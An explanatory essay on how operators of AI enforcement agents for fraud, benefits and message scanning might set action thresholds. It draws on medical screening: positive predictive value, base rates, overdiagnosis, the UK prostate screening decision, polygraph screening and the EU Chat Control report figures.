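# Setting action thresholds for AI enforcement agents: lessons from population screening

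## How screening works and what it has in common with automated enforcement

Population screening tests people with no known symptoms of a disease to find the few who have it or are likely to develop it. Governments screen for breast, bowel and cervical cancer, among other conditions. Enforcement agents are AI systems that do something similar outside medicine. They search a whole population of customers, claimants or users for violations such as fraud, abuse or threats, and can impose or trigger consequences, including suspensions, stopped payments and reports to the police.

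The operator of an enforcement agent has to choose its action thresholds. An action threshold is the probability of a real violation above which a given response does more good than harm. Screening bodies have worked on the medical version of this choice for about four decades, and have had to deal with both false alarms and correct findings that leave the patient worse off.

### What happens to people who attend screening

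Doctors test sick patients to find the cause of their symptoms, whereas screening generally tests healthy people with a low prior probability of disease. False positives and the harms of treatment therefore matter more in screening than in a clinic, as the textbook chapter *Screening tests* (Newman and Kohn, 2018) explains. The British guidance *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve that most people pass through. The rest have a positive result, which is still far from a diagnosis. The provider offers them a further investigation and perhaps a diagnostic test after that, and they may decline at each stage.

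Breast screening in England illustrates this chain. The NHS, the public health service, invites women for a first mammogram (a breast X-ray) between the ages of 50 and 53 and then every three years until they turn 71. According to *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 96 of every 100 women who attend need nothing further. The other 4 are recalled (invited back) for further tests, which may include ultrasound or a biopsy (the removal of a small tissue sample). One of the 4 is found to have cancer. NHS England (2026), in *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers found*, reported 2.15 million women screened and 19,291 cancers found in 2024/25. At 4 recalls per 100, roughly 86,000 women would have been recalled that year, well over 60,000 of whom did not have cancer.

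Screening helps people only if the treatment that follows it does. Newman and Kohn's starkest example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors looked for a type of extra heartbeat in people who had survived a heart attack, because those beats predict sudden death, and gave drugs to suppress them. The detection was correct and the drugs suppressed the beats, but the death rate among treated patients was nearly three times as high as among untreated patients. Patients would have been better off if nobody had looked for the extra beats, and Newman and Kohn cite an estimate that the practice caused 50,000 excess deaths in the United States.

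### The bodies that decide what to screen for

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS on whether to start, continue, change or withdraw screening programmes. It answers to the chief medical officers of the four UK countries. In *UK NSC evidence review process*, the committee says a screening test should identify people "more likely to be helped than harmed" by the tests or treatment that follow. That standard is harder to meet than finding the disease, and many proposals do not meet it. When officials last updated *Evidence and recommendations* (2014), in 2015, the committee had over 100 conditions in its database and recommended screening for just over 30 of them.

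The American counterpart is the US Preventive Services Task Force, created in 1984. The health secretary appoints its 16 volunteer members. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States Preventive Services Task Force* (2025) sets out its grades. An A or B means that clinicians should offer the service, and most private insurers must then cover it without charge. A C means that clinicians should offer it selectively, and a D means that the task force discourages it. An I means that the evidence is too poor or too conflicting to judge. Grades for the same test can differ by group. Colorectal cancer screening has a B for people aged 45 to 49, an A for those aged 50 to 75 and a C for those over 75.

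The health secretary named eight new members to the Task Force in September 2026, after what Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026) called more than a year of disruption. Its November meeting was the first to take up recommendations since March 2025, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), a commentary from an American association of health researchers. The commentary also contrasts specialists, who start from the disease and reason about how best to find and treat it, with the Task Force, which starts from people who are well and asks whether a service does them more good than harm. A fraud team is in the specialists' position, because it sees fraud all day and sees much less of the honest customers its tools affect.

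### What an enforcement agent does

The payments company Stripe already automates enforcement with Radar, its fraud-prevention system. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, Radar evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and selects an action in under 100 milliseconds. Other agents would follow the same pattern with different data. A benefits agency might compare claims with payroll records and stop payments to people whose income appears too high to qualify. An online service might scan account activity for signs of spam, stolen passwords or threats, and suspend the most suspicious accounts.

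An agent can respond to a case in three ways. It can act alone, imposing the consequence with no human decision beforehand. It can flag the case for a human to decide. Or it can abstain, taking no action and opening no review. (Some machine-learning papers use "abstain" for handing a case to a human, which counts as flagging here.) The Radar actions in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* fit this scheme fairly well. Blocking a payment is acting alone, sending it to review is flagging, and allowing it is abstaining. Radar can also ask the customer for an extra authentication step, which can serve as a confirmatory check, meaning a second, different test used only on cases the first test marked positive.

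In practice, a single rule can flag a case for human review and also act on it automatically. One sample rule in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends a payment to review and pauses payouts in the meantime. The rule resembles a flag because a person will look at the case, but the pause is itself a consequence, and the system imposes it on its own before anyone has made a decision.

### Four measures and one example

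Suppose a payment platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of the checked population that has committed the violation (or has the disease), is 0.1%. The platform tests every account. The test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of legitimate accounts (or people without the disease) that it clears, is 99%.

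| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the test | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Cleared by the test | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent accounts. It also marks 1% of the 999,000 honest ones, which is 9,990. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are real cases, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. In general:

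$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that a test marks a fraudulent account, and specificity is the probability that it clears a legitimate one. The operator needs to know how likely a marked account is to be fraudulent, which depends heavily on the base rate of fraud. If legitimate accounts outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, a test that is 90% sensitive and 99% specific marks about 11 times as many legitimate accounts as fraudulent ones, although people who hear those percentages tend to expect that a marked account is almost certainly fraudulent.

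Overall accuracy doesn't help either. This test is right for 98.99% of accounts, but one that cleared every account would be right for 99.9% and catch no fraud.

Breast screening shows how much the base rate matters. Of every 100 women screened, 4 are recalled and 1 of those 4 has cancer. Mammography therefore wrongly recalls about 3% of women without cancer, three times the false-alarm rate of the platform's test. Yet about 25% of recalls lead to a cancer diagnosis, while 8% of the accounts flagged by the platform are fraudulent, because cancer is roughly ten times as common among the women screened as fraud is among the accounts. Scientific American's *The Math behind Screening Tests* gives the example of an invented cancer that affects 0.4% of people, with a test that catches 99.5% of cases and wrongly marks 1% of healthy people as positive. In that example, 28.6% of the people who test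 positive have the cancer. The article notes that the same arithmetic applies to a search for terrorists.

Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* explains false declines using the same two rates as the platform example, with 0.1% of transactions fraudulent and 1.0% of legitimate ones blocked. Stripe reports a much lower error rate for its own product, Radar, which it says wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If the example's test matched that rate and still caught 900 frauds, it would mark 999 honest accounts, and slightly less than half of all marked accounts would be fraudulent. Volume also matters, because wrongly blocking 0.1% of a billion honest payments means blocking a million of them.

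### Moving the cut-off

Most detection systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. The 90% and 99% in the example therefore apply only at one cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest accounts. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical when the scores of honest and fraudulent accounts overlap.

| Cut-off | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest accounts marked | Positive predictive value |
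|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 300 | 700 | 100 | 75% |
| High | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Middle (the running example) | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Low | 970 | 30 | 49,950 | 2% |

The number of honest accounts marked for each extra fraud caught rises steeply as the cut-off is lowered. Going from the very high cut-off to the high one catches 300 more frauds and marks about 900 more honest accounts, or 3 for each fraud. The next step down marks about 30 honest accounts for each extra fraud, and the last one about 570. Among the accounts that only the lowest cut-off marks, fewer than 1 in 500 are fraudulent, which is not much better than choosing accounts at random.

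An agent that can act alone, flag or abstain needs two cut-offs. Suppose the platform's agent suspends accounts by itself above the very high cut-off, flags those between the very high and middle cut-offs for human review, and abstains below the middle one. The agent then suspends 400 accounts, 100 of them honest. Human reviewers receive 10,490 cases, of which about 6% are fraudulent. The remaining 100 frauds are neither suspended nor reviewed.

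The choice of cut-offs depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on who assesses that harm, so the score alone can't determine it. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* offers merchants three options, from "Maximize protection" through a balanced setting to "Maximize revenue". Stripe is at least open about this being a business choice. But an honest customer's trouble counts in that choice mainly as a lost sale, and someone whose rent payment is blocked by a false alarm would probably assess the harm differently.

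### Correct findings that help nobody

All four measures count a true positive as a success, but in screening a correct detection can lead to harm. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the person. The NHS breast screening guide calls it the main risk of taking part, because doctors cannot always predict which cancers will become life-threatening and a woman may therefore have treatment she did not need. The counterpart in enforcement is needless enforcement, which is action on a real violation that would have done no harm or would have ended by itself. For example, a benefit claimant who reports a change in working hours a week late has broken a rule, but if the report was already on its way, stopping the payment only makes the claimant miss a bill. An agent that often acted this way could still have a positive predictive value of 100%.

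### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Screening and automated enforcement both apply an imperfect test to a large population that is mostly healthy or innocent, so even a small error rate produces many errors. *The pros and cons of screening* warns that incorrect results and unnecessary treatments "could quickly add up", harming many people and straining the services that deal with them. In both fields, the tester initiates the test. *Welcome to screening* (2014), a post on the UK Health Security Agency's blog, argues that people have reason to be annoyed or alarmed if screening harms them, because they did not ask for it. This applies even more to an account holder who never knew about the check.

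The harms also fall on similar groups. Newman and Kohn sort them by who bears them. Everyone tested loses at least some time or, in enforcement, some privacy. People with a negative result may trust it too much. People with a positive result face follow-up, treatment and being labelled. People outside the programme can also be harmed when it takes money from something more useful.

Commercial pressure pushes in the same direction. The number of sick people limits the market for treatment, but as Newman and Kohn observe, the market for screening has no such limit, and companies, hospitals, charities and researchers all have reasons to want more of it. Fraud detection vendors are in much the same position, since every transaction could be checked.

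The largest difference is that health services offer screening, while authorities and companies impose enforcement. In an American telephone survey that Newman and Kohn describe, 38% of respondents had had at least one false-positive screening result. Of those, more than 40% called the experience very scary or the scariest time of their lives, but 98% were glad they had taken the test. They had taken it for their own benefit. A customer whose account a platform freezes by mistake has no comparable reason to be glad, because the check mostly benefits other people.

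An agent that suspends an account on a score alone also skips the steps that screening puts between a positive result and treatment. After an abnormal screening mammogram, doctors order further tests before any surgery, and the patient can refuse those tests.

Finally, violators adapt to detection, unlike tumours. Fraudsters probe a system and change their methods when it blocks them, which is why Stripe sells risk controls that adjust automatically to new fraud patterns. A sensitivity of 90% measured in January may be much lower by June. Consent and evasion both change the calculation of benefit and harm that screening bodies usually make.

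## Deciding whether to look for a violation at all

A cut-off only matters once someone has decided to run a search. Screening bodies make that decision separately, and they often decide against screening. The UK National Screening Committee rejected general screening for prostate cancer in 2020 and again in 2026, although the blood test finds real cancers and a large trial has shown that regular testing prevents some deaths. Enforcement operators can easily skip this decision because they usually hold the data already and another check costs almost nothing.

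### The criteria for starting a programme

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* by J. M. G. Wilson, a doctor at the British health ministry, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Screening bodies still build on its ten criteria. The table paraphrases them and pairs each with a question for anyone considering an enforcement agent.

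| Wilson and Jungner's criterion | Question for enforcement |
|---|---|
| The condition is an important health problem | How much harm does the violation do, and to whom? |
| An accepted treatment exists | Does the sanction stop or repair that harm? |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Are there enough investigators and appeal staff for the cases the search will produce? |
| The disease has a recognisable early stage | Can the agent detect the violation before the damage happens? |
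| A suitable test exists | Can the agent tell violators from other people with the data it has? |
| The population finds the test acceptable | Would people accept the check if they knew about it? |
| Doctors understand the natural course of the disease | What happens to such violations if nobody intervenes? |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Which violators face a sanction, and which get a reminder or nothing? |
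| The cost is in proportion to medical spending as a whole | Would the same money prevent more harm elsewhere? |
| Case-finding is a continuing process | Will someone keep checking and updating the search? |

The hardest of these questions to answer is probably what happens if nobody intervenes. Suppose a benefits agency finds claimants whose payroll records show more income than they declared. Some will correct the figure next month and others never will. The agency can learn the proportions only by leaving a sample of discrepancies alone and watching them.

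Early action also has to achieve more than later action would. Suspending a stolen account before the thief withdraws any money may prevent the entire loss. Stopping a benefit payment three weeks before the claimant would have corrected the record saves at most three weeks of overpayment, which the agency could probably have recovered anyway.

An organisation needs a policy on whom to act against before it starts looking for violations. If two experienced caseworkers review the same confirmed violation and one closes the account while the other sends a reminder, the organisation has no agreed policy. An agent trained on their decisions will apply some mixture of their habits to everyone.

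The current UK criteria cover the condition, the test, the pathway after a positive result and the treatment, according to the British government's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) of prostate screening. They keep most of the 1968 list but require more proof. A programme needs evidence from randomised trials that it reduces death or illness, and its benefits must outweigh its harms, including overdiagnosis. Health services should also have tried cost-effective prevention first. The prevention requirement is useful in enforcement because an agency that fills in claimants' income from payroll records may have few late income reports left to find.

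The UK National Screening Committee also judges the whole pathway, including diagnostic tests and treatment, by its effect on everyone invited (*UK NSC opens consultation on draft prostate cancer screening recommendation*, 2025). A vendor's accuracy figures for a fraud detector cover only the equivalent of the screening test. They leave out the appeals process and what happens to a claimant who has no money in the meantime.

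### What the prostate trials found

The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood that both healthy and cancerous prostate cells make. Harmless enlargement of the prostate or an infection can raise the level of this protein. Prostate cancer is also often harmless. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2018) cites autopsy studies that found prostate cancer in more than 20% of men in their fifties and more than 33% of men in their seventies who had died of other causes.

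The best evidence that PSA screening saves lives comes from a randomised trial that began in eight European countries in 1993. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 162,236 men, aged 55 to 69 when they joined, after a median of 23 years. About 1.4% of the men offered repeated PSA tests had died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the control group. The death rate was 13% lower with screening, an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points. Screening prevented one death for every 456 men invited and every 12 men diagnosed.

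At 16 years the same trial had prevented one death per 628 men invited and per 18 diagnosed. The ratio improved because most prostate cancers grow slowly. Diagnosis and the side effects of treatment come soon after the test, but the death that screening prevents may have been two decades away. A short evaluation therefore makes prostate screening look worse than it is. It probably makes an enforcement agent look better than it is, because the blocked payments show up on the first day and the evictions, lost customers and successful appeals come later.

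The British CAP trial tested a weaker intervention, a single invitation to a PSA test, in a study of 415,357 men. Only about a third of those invited had a valid test. After 10 years there was no significant difference in prostate cancer deaths. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) reports a reduction of 0.09 percentage points after 15 years, which is about one death prevented per 1,100 men invited. A large American trial, PLCO, found no reduction after almost 15 years. But so many men in its control group also had PSA tests that the trial mostly compared organised with unorganised testing, as the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force points out.

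### Weighing two lives against twenty overdiagnoses

The UK National Screening Committee calculated what PSA screening would do for 1,000 men aged 50 to 60, assuming that men with a positive test have an MRI scan before any biopsy.

| Outcome among 1,000 men screened | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Positive PSA test | about 100 |
| Suspicious MRI scan, followed by a biopsy | 34 |
| Cancer diagnosis | 28 |
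| Overdiagnosis | up to 20 |
| Unnecessary treatment (included in the 20) | 12 |
| Lives saved | up to 2 |

Five years after surgery, about half of patients have erection problems and almost 20% leak urine, whether or not they needed the operation.

These figures are rougher than the table suggests. The committee took the diagnosis figures from a Swedish trial with four years of follow-up, and the death figures from the European and CAP trials. The European result works out to about 2.2 deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited, and the CAP result to 0.9. The overdiagnosis estimate rests partly on clinical judgement.

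Even so, the pathway is accurate. Of the 34 men who reach a biopsy, 28 have cancer, a positive predictive value of 82%, compared with 8% for the payment platform in the earlier example. The committee still rejected a general programme because up to 20 of the 28 correct findings help nobody and 12 of them lead to needless treatment. Likewise, a fraud team can show that 82% of its confirmed cases are real without showing that the search is worth running.

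### How the same trials support different policies

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force has given the PSA test three different grades. In 2008 it gave an I (insufficient evidence) for men under 75, as reprinted in its *Screening for Prostate Cancer* (2009). In 2012 it recommended against screening men of any age, according to *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (Mathur, 2017). That is a D, which means at least moderate certainty that a service has no net benefit or does more harm than good. In 2018 it changed the grade to a C for men aged 55 to 69 and kept the D for men 70 and older.

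A C grade means that the net benefit is small and depends on the person. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force estimated in 2018 that screening prevents about 1.3 prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men over 13 years, and that 20% to 50% of the men whose cancers it finds may be overdiagnosed. It told doctors to discuss the test with men in this age group and not to screen those who don't say they want it. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, notes that the change rested on limited new data. The Task Force opened an update in October 2023 and was still working on it in March 2026.

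The American and British positions are closer than the grades suggest, because the Task Force was mainly advising on conversations between doctors and patients, while the UK National Screening Committee was advising on whether the state should invite men for screening. British men without symptoms can also ask their doctor for a PSA test, and the committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) accepts that one man may reasonably choose the test and another refuse it. But a national programme would invite many thousands of men who had not asked, and the committee wants reliable evidence of net benefit across the whole population first.

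Specialists also disagree about what the European result implies. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data from The European Randomized*, Derek Rosario, a urologist who advises the committee, estimates that screening would have cut Britain's 12,000 annual prostate cancer deaths to about 10,400, but that some 18,000 men would have been diagnosed and treated to achieve this. Nick James, a professor of prostate cancer research, thinks the same results strengthen the case for screening, because MRI and modern treatment can remove much of the harm. Rosario responds that nobody yet has outcome data showing that the newer methods prevent as many deaths. The dispute is partly about facts the trial could not supply and partly about how many needless treatments are acceptable to prevent one death.

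Enforcement mostly can't use the American compromise of letting each person decide. A customer might ask a platform to check whether someone has stolen their account, but nobody asks to have their own benefit claim investigated. The operator therefore decides for everyone, as the British committee does. Its decision is harder because people can't decline the check, as they can with screening.

### The UK decision

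The committee's draft recommendation, published on 28 November 2025, proposed a PSA test every two years for men aged 45 to 61 with a harmful variant of BRCA1 or BRCA2, two genes that help to repair DNA. It opposed screening all men, Black men as a group, or men with a family history of cancer. A 12-week consultation drew 974 comments, 834 against the draft and 41 in favour.

The UK National Screening Committee narrowed the programme at its meeting on 26 March 2026. Its *UK NSC draft minutes March 2026* (2026) record a different decision for each group.

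| Group | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All men | No programme | Likely to cause more harm than good |
| Men with a family history but no BRCA2 variant | No programme | Likely to cause more harm than good |
| Men with a BRCA1 variant | Dropped from the draft | Risk not high enough for benefits to exceed harms |
| Black men without a BRCA2 variant | No programme for now | "We do not know" whether good would exceed harm |
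| Men with a BRCA2 variant and a family history | PSA test every two years from 45 to 61 | Likely to do more good than harm |

The committee published the recommendation on 28 May. Five days later Hodgson (2026), a health minister, told Parliament that the government had accepted it for England and would roll it out from 2027. The programme will reach only "a few thousand" men, according to pharmaphorum's *Review advises against broad NHS prostate cancer screening*.

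### The objections and the committee's replies

Patients, relatives and friends sent several hundred responses, and many wrote that a PSA test had saved a life. The UK National Screening Committee replied that a man whose cancer was found without symptoms cannot know whether the test helped him, because nobody can tell whether that cancer would ever have caused harm. A man who had needless surgery has as much reason to feel rescued as a man whose life the surgery saved. Enforcement teams can make a similar mistake, because each suspended account looks afterwards like a prevented loss, even if no loss would have followed.

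Prostate Cancer Research, a charity, paid for an outside review of the economic model behind the decision. According to its *Screening Update*, the reviewers found that the model left out MRI-led diagnosis. The committee calls this a misconception and says the model went from PSA test to MRI to biopsy. The committee's published account of the model confirms this. After the consultation, the committee also reran the model assuming cheaper and more accurate MRI, and general screening still failed.

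Prostate Cancer Research's complaint about old data, in *UK NSC’s draft recommendations on prostate cancer screening*, is harder to dismiss. The evidence that screening prevents deaths comes from trials that began before MRI was in routine use. The committee responds that it took quality-of-life data from recent NHS patients, and that newer methods can't yet be shown to prevent deaths because a reduction takes more than ten years to appear. This is true, but it means the evidence will always lag behind practice.

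The same charity objects that the modellers never tested a scenario in which an organised programme replaces some of the PSA testing that men already arrange through their doctors. The committee admits it doesn't know how a programme would affect such testing. An enforcement agent's results likewise need to be compared with those of staff working without one, who still follow up tip-offs and run their own checks, perhaps less accurately and less fairly.

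Other respondents argued that the NHS should use the PSA test because nothing better exists. The committee answered that the lack of an alternative does not justify a programme. An operator under pressure to do something about abuse will hear the same argument, and the same answer applies.

Charities disagreed about the decision. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026) supports it, arguing that the test isn't good enough for wider use. Prostate Cancer UK's *Closing the gap* (2026) backs screening for men with BRCA variants and agrees that the evidence for screening all men is insufficient, but says that the draft leaves out hundreds of thousands of men at the highest risk.

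### Restricting the search to a high-risk group

Searching only a high-risk group raises the base rate and therefore the positive predictive value, but it doesn't necessarily improve the balance of benefit and harm. For example, about 1 in 4 Black men in Britain will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lifetime, compared with 1 in 8 White men. According to the *Equality impact assessment*, screening may help Black men more than other men if their cancers are more aggressive. If their cancers are more common but no more aggressive, screening would mainly lead to more Black men suffering side effects, perhaps without much gain in survival.

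The trials can't show which is true. Only 4% of the men in PLCO were African American, and the European trial reported no results by race. The draft-stage version of the UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* includes an estimate by the committee's modellers for Black men tested every four years from age 50 to 62. Over 15 years, screening would find 571 additional cancers and prevent 7 to 11 deaths, or roughly 50 to 80 extra diagnoses per death prevented. This was one of the less uncertain scenarios.

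Men with a BRCA2 variant and a family history get prostate cancer more often, at a younger age and in a more aggressive form, so finding it early is more likely to help them. A family history alone is a poor basis for choosing whom to screen, because about a third of all men have one and screening those men has much the same balance of benefit and harm as screening everyone.

An enforcement agent needs a filter for serious violations that quick action can stop. Violations might be common among newly opened accounts but mostly minor, such as incomplete profiles. Accounts whose password and bank details both changed within an hour might have a lower base rate of violations, but they would still be the better group to search because some of those violations would be thefts in progress.

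Selecting a group raises different fairness concerns in screening and in enforcement. Campaigners object to the exclusion of Black men from prostate screening because screening might save these men's lives. In enforcement, the selected group bears the false alarms. An agency that searches by nationality or neighbourhood puts that burden on the group's innocent members, and will then find violations mainly where it has looked. Selecting by conduct, such as a sudden change of bank details, is easier to defend.

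### What each verdict means for an enforcement agent

A refusal means that the operator doesn't run the search, even with a very high cut-off. A higher cut-off reduces false alarms, but it may not reduce needless enforcement. The operator can still investigate complaints, just as doctors still test men who have symptoms. Scoring everyone "only to monitor" still counts as running the search, and staff who hold a list of suspects will probably find reasons to act on it. In a British treatment trial, 61% of the men whose cancers were only being monitored moved to surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years, and not always because the cancer had progressed.

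A narrow programme has written limits on whom to check, for what and how often. The modellers compared 22 schedules of repeat testing for men with BRCA variants. Testing every two years from 45 to 61 had the second-lowest rate of overdiagnosis, and the schedule with the lowest rate found fewer cancers. In the later analysis of BRCA2 carriers alone, yearly testing was not cost-effective. So more frequent checking is not necessarily better, even in a group where searching is justified. The committee hopes to add other groups as evidence for each arrives. An operator could treat its agent the same way, so that permission to search for stolen accounts would not let it search for late income reports.

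A verdict of "not enough evidence" calls for a study. For prostate cancer screening in Britain, that study is TRANSFORM, a randomised trial comparing several screening methods, including fast MRI scans and genetic risk scores. *Prostate cancer screening UK* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine) reports that the trial began recruiting in November 2025 with £42 million of funding and is expected to enrol 300,000 men. The government has since promised up to £18 million more, and plans to invite all eligible Black men aged 45 to 74 to the second stage if the first succeeds. It is also paying to keep the UK National Screening Committee's economic model up to date for three years, according to the committee's *The UK NSC’s prostate cancer screening model will remain open and under* (2026). The committee expects to complete its next review in 2029 or 2030.

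ADPH (2026), the association of British public health directors, warned that starting a wider programme now could make the trial's results hard to interpret. An operator that switches on an agent for every customer has the same problem, because it has no unsearched group left for comparison. It could instead run the agent on a random share of accounts, after setting a date for the decision and the result that would justify extending the search. Waiting harms Black men if screening would have helped them, and fraud victims if the agent would have protected them. Without a study and a decision date, those responsible can keep refusing for lack of evidence and never have to justify it.

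## Estimating how common violations are and how many false alarms follow

Before launching an agent, an operator needs to know roughly how common the violation is, because the number of wrong positive results can't be worked out without this base rate. The figures a fraud team already has are often misleading.

### Measuring the base rate before launch

The most direct way to estimate how common violations are is to draw accounts at random from the whole population and investigate each one fully, including those that look ordinary. If investigators examine only the accounts in the sample that look suspicious, they will miss every violation that doesn't.

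Estimating the rate of a rare violation requires a large sample. Suppose the payment platform from the earlier example doesn't yet know that 0.1% of its accounts are fraudulent. The table shows what it would typically find, with a 95% interval (a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples). The last column is based on the example's test, which is 90% sensitive and 99% specific.

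| Accounts investigated | Frauds found | 95% interval for the base rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.2% to 33% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.03% to 0.23% | 3% to 17% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.06% to 0.15% | 5% to 12% |

After 1,000 investigations, the platform still can't tell whether a third of its positive results would be real or almost none. It also has a 37% chance of finding no fraud in those investigations. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of *n* contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 1,000 investigations, that is 0.3%, three times the real rate.

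The operator can save work by sampling marked and cleared accounts separately. In the example, the test marks 10,890 accounts and clears 989,110. Investigating 1,000 of the marked accounts would turn up about 83 frauds, which implies roughly 900 among all marked accounts, give or take 190. Investigating 10,000 of the cleared accounts would turn up about one fraud. Finding one is compatible with 3 to 550 missed frauds in total, and therefore with a sensitivity from about 60% to nearly 100%. Because this range is so wide, a vendor who quotes a sensitivity for a rare violation should be able to say how many cleared accounts were investigated.

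Investigators make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge 1 honest account in 200 to be fraudulent, a true rate of 0.1% will look like 0.6%. A second person can recheck every violation they find in the sample with little work, because there will be few of them.

A base rate taken from past investigations can be far too high for the whole platform. Suppose the fraud team investigated 5,000 accounts last year because of complaints or odd payments, and found that 40% were fraudulent. Those accounts resemble patients who already have symptoms. With a base rate of 40%, the test would have a positive predictive value of 98%, but on the whole platform that value is only 8%. Vendors' test data can mislead in the same way if half the accounts in it are fraudulent.

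### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A well-known calculation about lie detectors shows how a very low base rate affects the choice of cut-off. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to look for security risks among staff at its laboratories. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this practice and based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all about specific incidents and mostly mock crimes. The National Research Council committee that conducted the review then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On such a test, a randomly chosen spy's result looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee's 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this.

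| | Cut-off that catches most spies | Cut-off that spares most staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Moving from the stricter cut-off to the looser one catches 6 more spies and puts 1,559 more loyal employees under suspicion, about 260 for each additional spy. The employer then has to stall those people's careers or pay for hundreds of investigations. The stricter cut-off classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their access. Passing the test at this cut-off also provides almost no reassurance, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000. The committee worried that agencies that trusted the polygraph too much would relax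 their other security measures.

The National Research Council called this "an unacceptable choice" and concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen their staff. It explained that medicine can sometimes manage with an imperfect screening test because doctors usually have a more accurate test for the people who screen positive. No such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. If agencies used polygraph screening at all, the council wanted a failed test to trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee.

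The committee accepted that polygraphs may deter spies and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. An operator could defend an enforcement agent in the same way. But deterrence is a reason to tell people that checks exist, not to suspend the particular people a weak test flags.

### The dispute over scanning private messages in the EU

The committee knew who the spies were in the polygraph example because the example was hypothetical. Real programmes mostly have counts of reports, which are easy to misread. One example is the European debate over scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material, widely known as Chat Control.

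Online services report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation, which forwards the reports that concern Germany to the BKA, the German federal criminal police. BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse, counts 205,728 forwarded reports in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were criminally relevant under German law.

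*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the other half as false reports, as does Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament it quotes. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-protection groups, lists as a myth the claim that detecting new abuse material will cause many false positives. Both sides could be right if they are measuring different things. Suppose a scanner checks a billion harmless messages and wrongly reports 100,000 of them, and also correctly reports 100,000 illegal messages. Half of its reports are wrong, yet it wrongly reported only 0.01% of the harmless messages. The German figures don't include the number of harmless messages scanned, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

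The 48% is an imperfect measure of wrong reports, because a scanner may correctly recognise an image that breaks a company's rules or American law but not German law. The figure also reflects the whole chain of company, NCMEC and police, and some reports may have nothing to do with private messages. A "criminally relevant" report doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was guilty or that a child became safer. *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the AfD party, asked the government in September 2026 how many of the 106,353 reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. An evaluation would need those figures and an estimate of what the scanners miss.

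Clear false alarms happen. In *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (2026), Meister reports that the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material when the content was two legal YouTube videos. Apparently nobody at the BKA had looked at the videos, and the agency admitted the error only after journalists asked.

EU privacy rules forbid services from monitoring messages without users' consent, but a temporary exemption had allowed voluntary scanning since 2021. On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and it lapsed on 3 April. The EU restored it in July. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, reports that the new exemption lasts until 3 April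 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The gap between April and July was a poor natural experiment, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds. The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but it still received more than 10,000 a month and found no clear link between the lapse and a slight drop. Meister concludes that the law is unnecessary, but the figures can't show what would happen if scanning stopped.

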